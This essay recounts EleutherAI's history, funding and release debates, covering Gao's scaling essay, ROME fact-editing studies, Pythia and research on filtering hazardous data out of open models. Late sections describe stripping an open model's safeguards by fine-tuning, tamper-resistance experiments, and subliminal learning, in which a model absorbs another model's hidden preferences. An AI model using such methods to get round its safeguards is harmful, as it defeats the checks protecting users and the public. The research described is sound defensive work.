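Some of EleutherAI's critics shared its worries about AI. Leahy applied for money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks. According to one evaluator, the fund declined because EleutherAI's work seemed to be mostly capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The fund told Leahy it would be interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research.

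EleutherAI's leadership later replied that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years and had been easy to deal with. This does not really contradict the fund, because the grant was for interpretability research, not for building models. Both funders were interested in the group's safety research, but the fund doubted whether building and publishing models counted as safety research.

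Leahy thought that critics exaggerated how much EleutherAI had sped up AI development. He said in the 2022 interview that people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, unlike the alignment community, had understood the importance of scale very quickly. Cottier's estimates support his view for the leading laboratories.

Another objection came up in an online discussion of that interview. The interviewer, defending EleutherAI, asked whether its founders, once the project was under way, were supposed to delete the server or tell people who had worked for months that the model would stay private. Another participant answered that this described a general way humanity might bring a catastrophe on itself. A project can start as a hobby and gather so many contributors and so much goodwill that nobody feels able to stop it, even if the risks turn out to be larger than expected.

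The deal with CoreWeave made this problem worse, because when EleutherAI committed to publishing the weights, it was more than a year away from having a finished model to test. The risk was small in this case, since the group was copying a model whose abilities OpenAI had already described.

Leahy replied that EleutherAI could keep things to itself and had done so. He said it had discovered at least two ways of getting more out of language models before anyone else and had kept both secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The group published it later. The example helps his case, but keeping quiet about an idea that a few people have had is much easier than cancelling a model that many volunteers have worked on for a year.

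### Leahy's changing practice

Leahy had faced the same question before EleutherAI existed. In 2019, when OpenAI was holding back the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, Leahy, then a student, trained a model of the same size on Google's chips in about a week. On 6 June Leahy (2019) posted a long essay defending his plan to release the model and asking readers to change his mind. A week later he announced that he would not release it.

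Leahy had spent an hour talking to people at OpenAI, who did not quite persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody will someday build a truly dangerous model, and that developers need to be in the habit of taking each other's safety concerns seriously by then. Ignoring OpenAI's concern would set a bad precedent, even if the concern was mistaken.

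Little was lost by keeping the model private, because it performed poorly. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reported a perplexity of 109.47 on LAMBADA, against 8.63 for the real GPT-2, and 43.79 on WikiText2, against 18.67 (lower is better). Leahy doubted that the model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

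By 2021 he was helping to publish copies of models that OpenAI had withheld partly for fear of misuse, which is hard to reconcile with his 2019 argument that restraint is worth practising even when the model is harmless. EleutherAI does not address this conflict in the companion post, where it argues that withholding fails as a security measure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had acted on the 2019 principle when it trained a model like GPT-2. It followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect, although it disagreed about the danger.

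In March 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company that kept its research private by default. It would decide case by case whether to release models. Leahy was concerned about infohazards, true information that could cause harm if it spread. He expected that people trying to make models safer would stumble on ways to make them more powerful, and he wanted time to think before publishing because nobody can take back published information.

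Leahy denied that this was a deep shift. He said EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything, only particular models for particular reasons. He also expressed less certainty than the companion post had. In the interview, he said that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", though he didn't think it was, and he mentioned the interpretability papers that had used it.

A group of critics who reviewed Conjecture did not accept this. They wrote that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other with no substantial new evidence and little public explanation, and that he might do so again. They added that a cynic could conclude he favoured openness while it brought him rewards and secrecy once he was working with more cautious people. One reader objected that criticism like this discourages people from changing their minds in public.

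Both sides are partly right. A year before Conjecture existed, the companion post had already ruled out releasing some models, so the critics overstated Leahy's earlier position. But the default did change from public to private, and Leahy had run into the danger he gave as the reason before 2022, on EleutherAI's open server.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as its US Executive Director. Since mid-2025, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on the risk of extinction and the need for a worldwide ban. In 2021 EleutherAI had written that there was very little anyone could do to stop well-funded actors from acquiring large models, whereas a ban depends on governments being able to stop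 them. The two positions are compatible if a treaty can stop these actors even though one company's secrecy cannot, but EleutherAI did not discuss government action in 2021.

### Does the argument apply to today's open models?

EleutherAI was defending the release of models well behind the leading ones. GPT-J came out a year after GPT-3 and matched only one of its smaller versions. The best open-weight models are now much closer to the leading models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The gap may differ in other fields. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8.

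This weakens the claim that models of this size are known to be harmless. People had a year's experience with GPT-3 before GPT-J appeared in 2021. A gap of four to seven months leaves less time to find out what a closed model can do before an open one can do it too. Experience with closed models is also an imperfect guide to open ones, because developers of closed models can watch for misuse and block it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes a similar point in its headline.

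The prediction that one company's caution would not stop others has held up better. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (September 2026), Hall sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that safeguards can do little when they depend on the developer. Hedlin argues that the United States must make safer open-weight models a national priority or leave the field to China. EleutherAI reasoned similarly in 2021, but it mainly wanted open models to be available, while Hedlin wants them to be safer. Khawam is less fatalistic and thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points.

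The institute's estimate is the only measurement among these sources, and it measures what open models can do, not how much harm people have done with them. But it is enough to show that the 2021 argument does not automatically apply to today's open models. They would comply with Leahy's later rule against releasing anything beyond the state of the art, since they still trail the closed ones. Whether they meet the companion post's condition, that models of their kind are known not to be catastrophic, depends on how dangerous the best closed models were about half a year earlier.

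## What alignment research did the group want, and what did its models make possible?

The retrospective cites one piece of alignment research, an essay on scaling that Leo Gao posted in June 2021. Gao described it as mostly personal intuition and expected experiments to prove it wrong within a year. The essay explains what he hoped people could do with large language models and why the models worried him.

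### Gao's two scenarios

Gao starts from the idea that a program can't predict text perfectly without modelling whatever produced it. A weak model can rely on word patterns, but this becomes harder as the training text becomes more varied. Suppose a model has learned which words tend to follow which in Wikipedia articles, and its developers add millions of tweets. The word patterns in tweets are so different that the model has to learn them almost from scratch, while a model that represents the people who write both can reuse most of what it has learned. Gao compares this to a coin toss. A random number generator is enough to imitate a list of heads and tails, but simulating the physics may be an easier way to predict a sharp video of the toss.

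This matters for safety because two models could write equally well while working very differently inside. A model that had learned only word patterns might fail unpredictably when the world changed, and it would contain no concepts that researchers could find and use.

The scaling laws gave Gao a reason to think that models might get that far. If the curve that Kaplan and colleagues found continued indefinitely, prediction error would eventually reach zero, which is impossible because nobody can foresee exactly what a person will write next. The curve therefore has to stop somewhere. In Gao's weak scenario, it flattens while models still reason badly. Grammar and trivia affect far more tokens than logic does, so a model might use up its capacity memorizing facts such as the names of small towns. Such models would never become dangerous. In the strong scenario, a model runs out of easy patterns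 and can only improve by learning to reason. Its error would keep falling as smoothly as before, so developers would have little warning. Gao thought there was a fairly good chance of the strong scenario happening with models only a few orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3.

By late 2026 the weak scenario is no longer plausible, because language models carry out long programming tasks and prove new theorems. The strong scenario was closer, but as well as scaling up text prediction, developers trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. Gao had partly anticipated this. He noticed that GPT-3 seemed much more coherent when a person picked the best of several outputs, and concluded that the right extra training might improve it hugely. Reasoning seems to have improved quickly and visibly over several years, rather than in the sudden jump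 he feared.

Gao's most ambitious proposal was to extract a model of human values from a language model. To predict what people write, a language model has to represent what they care about. Researchers might find that representation with interpretability tools, or fine-tune the language model on a rough substitute for human values and hope it used the representation it already had. Gao wanted a weakly aligned system that could help people solve the full alignment problem, but he did not expect the extracted model of values to remain reliable if a powerful system tried hard to satisfy it. He gave the idea about a 10% chance of working.

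AI companies now do something like the fine-tuning half of this when they train a language model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores to train other models. Nobody has shown that such a model has learned human values rather than whatever makes raters choose an answer. The interpretability half was the kind of research that EleutherAI said outsiders needed the weights to do.

### Where does a model keep a fact?

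In 2022, Leahy defended the release of GPT-J by pointing to work from David Bau's laboratory. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and then to change it.

Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one internal state from the first run and measure how much of the answer comes back:

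effect = *P*(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − *P*(Seattle, with noise)

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the full version of GPT-2. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

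To test this, they treated part of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. Its weights form a matrix *W* that turns a key *k* (roughly, "Space Needle") into a value *v* (what the model knows about it). They computed the key *k*\*, searched for a value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix so that it returned *v*\* for *k*\*:

*W*_new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to the difference between *v*\* and what the matrix returned before. *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, which helps the edit leave other facts unchanged. This method, called ROME, got the model to give the new answer 99.8% of the time on a test of 10,000 facts. Meng and colleagues developed it mainly on GPT-2 XL but also applied it to GPT-J.

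*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit a model, using 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods normally change. ROME still worked at almost every layer tested, with an average success score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the others except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

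Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. When they changed the task to resemble tracing more closely, they found some relationship, but ignoring the tracing and editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better. So someone who wants to remove a dangerous fact from a model can't assume that tracing will show which weights to change.

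Researchers still use both methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different internal design, and compares Mamba with one of EleutherAI's later models. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) covers three newer editing methods that rely on the same finding about feed-forward layers.

These studies support EleutherAI's promise quite well. Both teams had to read a model's internal states and rewrite its weights, which OpenAI's service did not allow. Because GPT-J was public, a second team could also find the flaw in a natural interpretation of the first team's results. But the original discovery came from work on GPT-2 XL, which is consistent with the alignment researchers' advice to Leahy to use GPT-2.

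### Pythia and the study of training

GPT-J's weights show the result of training. To study how training produced that result, researchers need copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, and a record of the data it had been trained on by each one. If a model reproduces a passage from that data, they can then look up when it was trained on the passage and compare the checkpoints from before and after.

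EleutherAI had offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, and received no serious requests. It had more success with Pythia, a set of models it released on 16 December 2022. Two papers cited them within a week. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, according to the study *Hidden Holes* (2024). EleutherAI trained them all on the Pile in the same order, so researchers can compare models of different sizes at the same point in the text. In the paper *Pythia* (2023), EleutherAI and its collaborators used the models to study how to reduce gender bias, what models memorise, and how the frequency of a term in the training text affects what a model learns about it.

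Other developers have since published their own training records. On 2 December 2026 OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B with its checkpoints, code and training logs. It also published the data for the main phase of training, though GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) notes that the data for the last phase is still to come.

EleutherAI has also continued this line of research with a recent post in its *Research Notes* on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even though the output seems unrelated to them. The effect persisted when the two models differed in starting parameters, training text and size. Some models were better at passing on a preference and others at acquiring one. Subliminal learning matters for safety because developers often train new models on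 text generated by older ones.

### Would researchers have got such models anyway?

Without GPT-J, researchers would not have waited long for a substitute. By the time GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, Meta's FairSeq 13B was already public and about twice as large as GPT-J, and several larger models followed within the year. EleutherAI's releases therefore probably let research that needed a large model start less than a year earlier. That is still useful if time is short.

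Pythia would have been harder to replace, because companies have little reason to publish their models' exact training text, let alone its order. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post, argues that companies withhold these details because they fear competitors and copyright lawsuits, and that few academics can afford to train models themselves. By this reasoning, the group contributed more to safety research after it stopped trying to match GPT-3.

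EleutherAI came to a similar view when its members took stock in late 2022. They felt that the world no longer depended on them for access to large models, so they could now do the research they had wanted the models for.

### What became of the members

By then, many of the original members had left. Sid Black and Leahy had founded Conjecture, which soon had 18 full-time staff. Ben Wang, who wrote the software behind GPT-J, joined OpenAI to work on language models, and Gao went there to continue his alignment research. Most of the people who knew how to build image generators went to Stability AI, which makes them.

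Leahy said in the 2022 interview that of the five core members who changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four went into alignment. He also said that several professors had come to the server because of scaling and left convinced that alignment was important. The count is his own and leaves out core members who did not change jobs. Some of the four already cared about alignment when they joined, so it is hard to know what they would have done without EleutherAI. The group may have mattered most to them as a place to learn how to train large models, a skill few people outside the big companies had.

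The departures nearly ended EleutherAI, and from April to July 2022 members sometimes wondered whether it was over. People wanted to be where the research was happening, so each departure gave the others more reason to leave. Volunteers could also earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year with skills they had learned on the server. Biderman had offers from language-model companies but spent the summer planning how to revive the group. She moved her Pythia project into a public channel, persuaded others to run their research on the server, and helped contributors find part-time funding.

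In early 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time. Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders, though Leahy joined the board. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took over.

The institute is smaller today, with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, but it counts more than 200 papers from its research and over 100 million downloads of its models. It still trains newcomers, and in August 2025 it ran a summer research programme with no budget. It expected about 100 applications, received more than 500 and accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end. The programme led to at least four papers, usually the participants' first, on piano music, audio compression, false statements by language models and spatial reasoning in models that process images.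 Only the work on false statements has much to do with safety, so the programme seems to produce AI researchers in general more than alignment researchers.

### One attempt to add it all up

In the comments below his 2022 interview with Leahy, the interviewer tried to estimate EleutherAI's net effect. He used the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper as his unit, so −1 means that much harm. For each effect, he gave a range he thought 80% likely to contain the true value. The midpoints in the table are the averages of each range's two ends.

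| Effect | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Interesting researchers in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
| Models the group might release later | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Interesting AI researchers in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Core members moving into alignment | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in present-day AI methods | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
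| A place where both groups could talk | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Total, adding the ends | −1 to 3.275 | 1.14 |

He concluded that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm, while admitting that probabilities don't add up this way. The total would fall as low as −1 only if all eight effects came out near the bottom of their ranges. If the effects were independent, high and low results would often offset each other, and the total would have a narrower range. As a rough approximation, one can square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a half-width of 0.84, so the total would run from about 0.3 to 2.0. This makes EleutherAI look better, since even the low end is above zero.

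But the guesses are not independent, and the good effects overlap. Someone who came to the server to talk about scaling, became interested in alignment and then changed careers could count in three rows. Halving the four positive rows to allow for the overlap would reduce the midpoint of the total from 1.14 to about 0.09.

All four positive rows concern people's interests and careers. The interviewer thought GPT-J itself had probably done slightly more harm than good, even after allowing for the research that used it. His result therefore gives little support to the retrospective's argument that public models would help safety research. It depends on how the good done by a few more alignment researchers compares with the unmeasured harm of a paper. The biggest negative guess, about later models, now looks too pessimistic, because EleutherAI soon shifted from building ever larger models to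 studying them.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models

In recent years EleutherAI has worked on a problem with its practice of releasing model weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, often within a few hundred training steps. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford asked whether a model would be safer if it had never been trained on dangerous material.

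They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with Pythia's design on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of these models, they removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the team discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In another, a small language model reviewed flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

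The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version without the multiple-choice options. The filtered models scored close to chance, with little or no loss on tests of general ability.

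The team then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models improved but still had noticeably less knowledge than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training failed much sooner, some even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so many people could afford a longer one. They think collecting good training text would be harder, since the test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example from a web search. Another safeguard helped with this, but no combination the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. Filtering also seems to work for specific knowledge but not for behaviour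 such as writing abuse, which doesn't depend on precise facts. The models were small and deliberately undertrained, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to stronger ones.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi built on this work in *DETER*, reporting that developers can go further than filtering. During pretraining, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text, which served as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a filtered one to catch up with an unfiltered model. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which includes experiments on Pythia and the *Deep Ignorance* models, warns that removing information does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering. Filtering also remains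 difficult. The AI company Thinking Machines, in its call for proposals *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, asks for better ways to find hazardous documents without throwing out large amounts of harmless science.

EleutherAI wants more researchers outside companies to study pretraining, which it thinks falling GPU prices have made affordable enough. It now runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, one of its programmes for the wider research community, with the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI.
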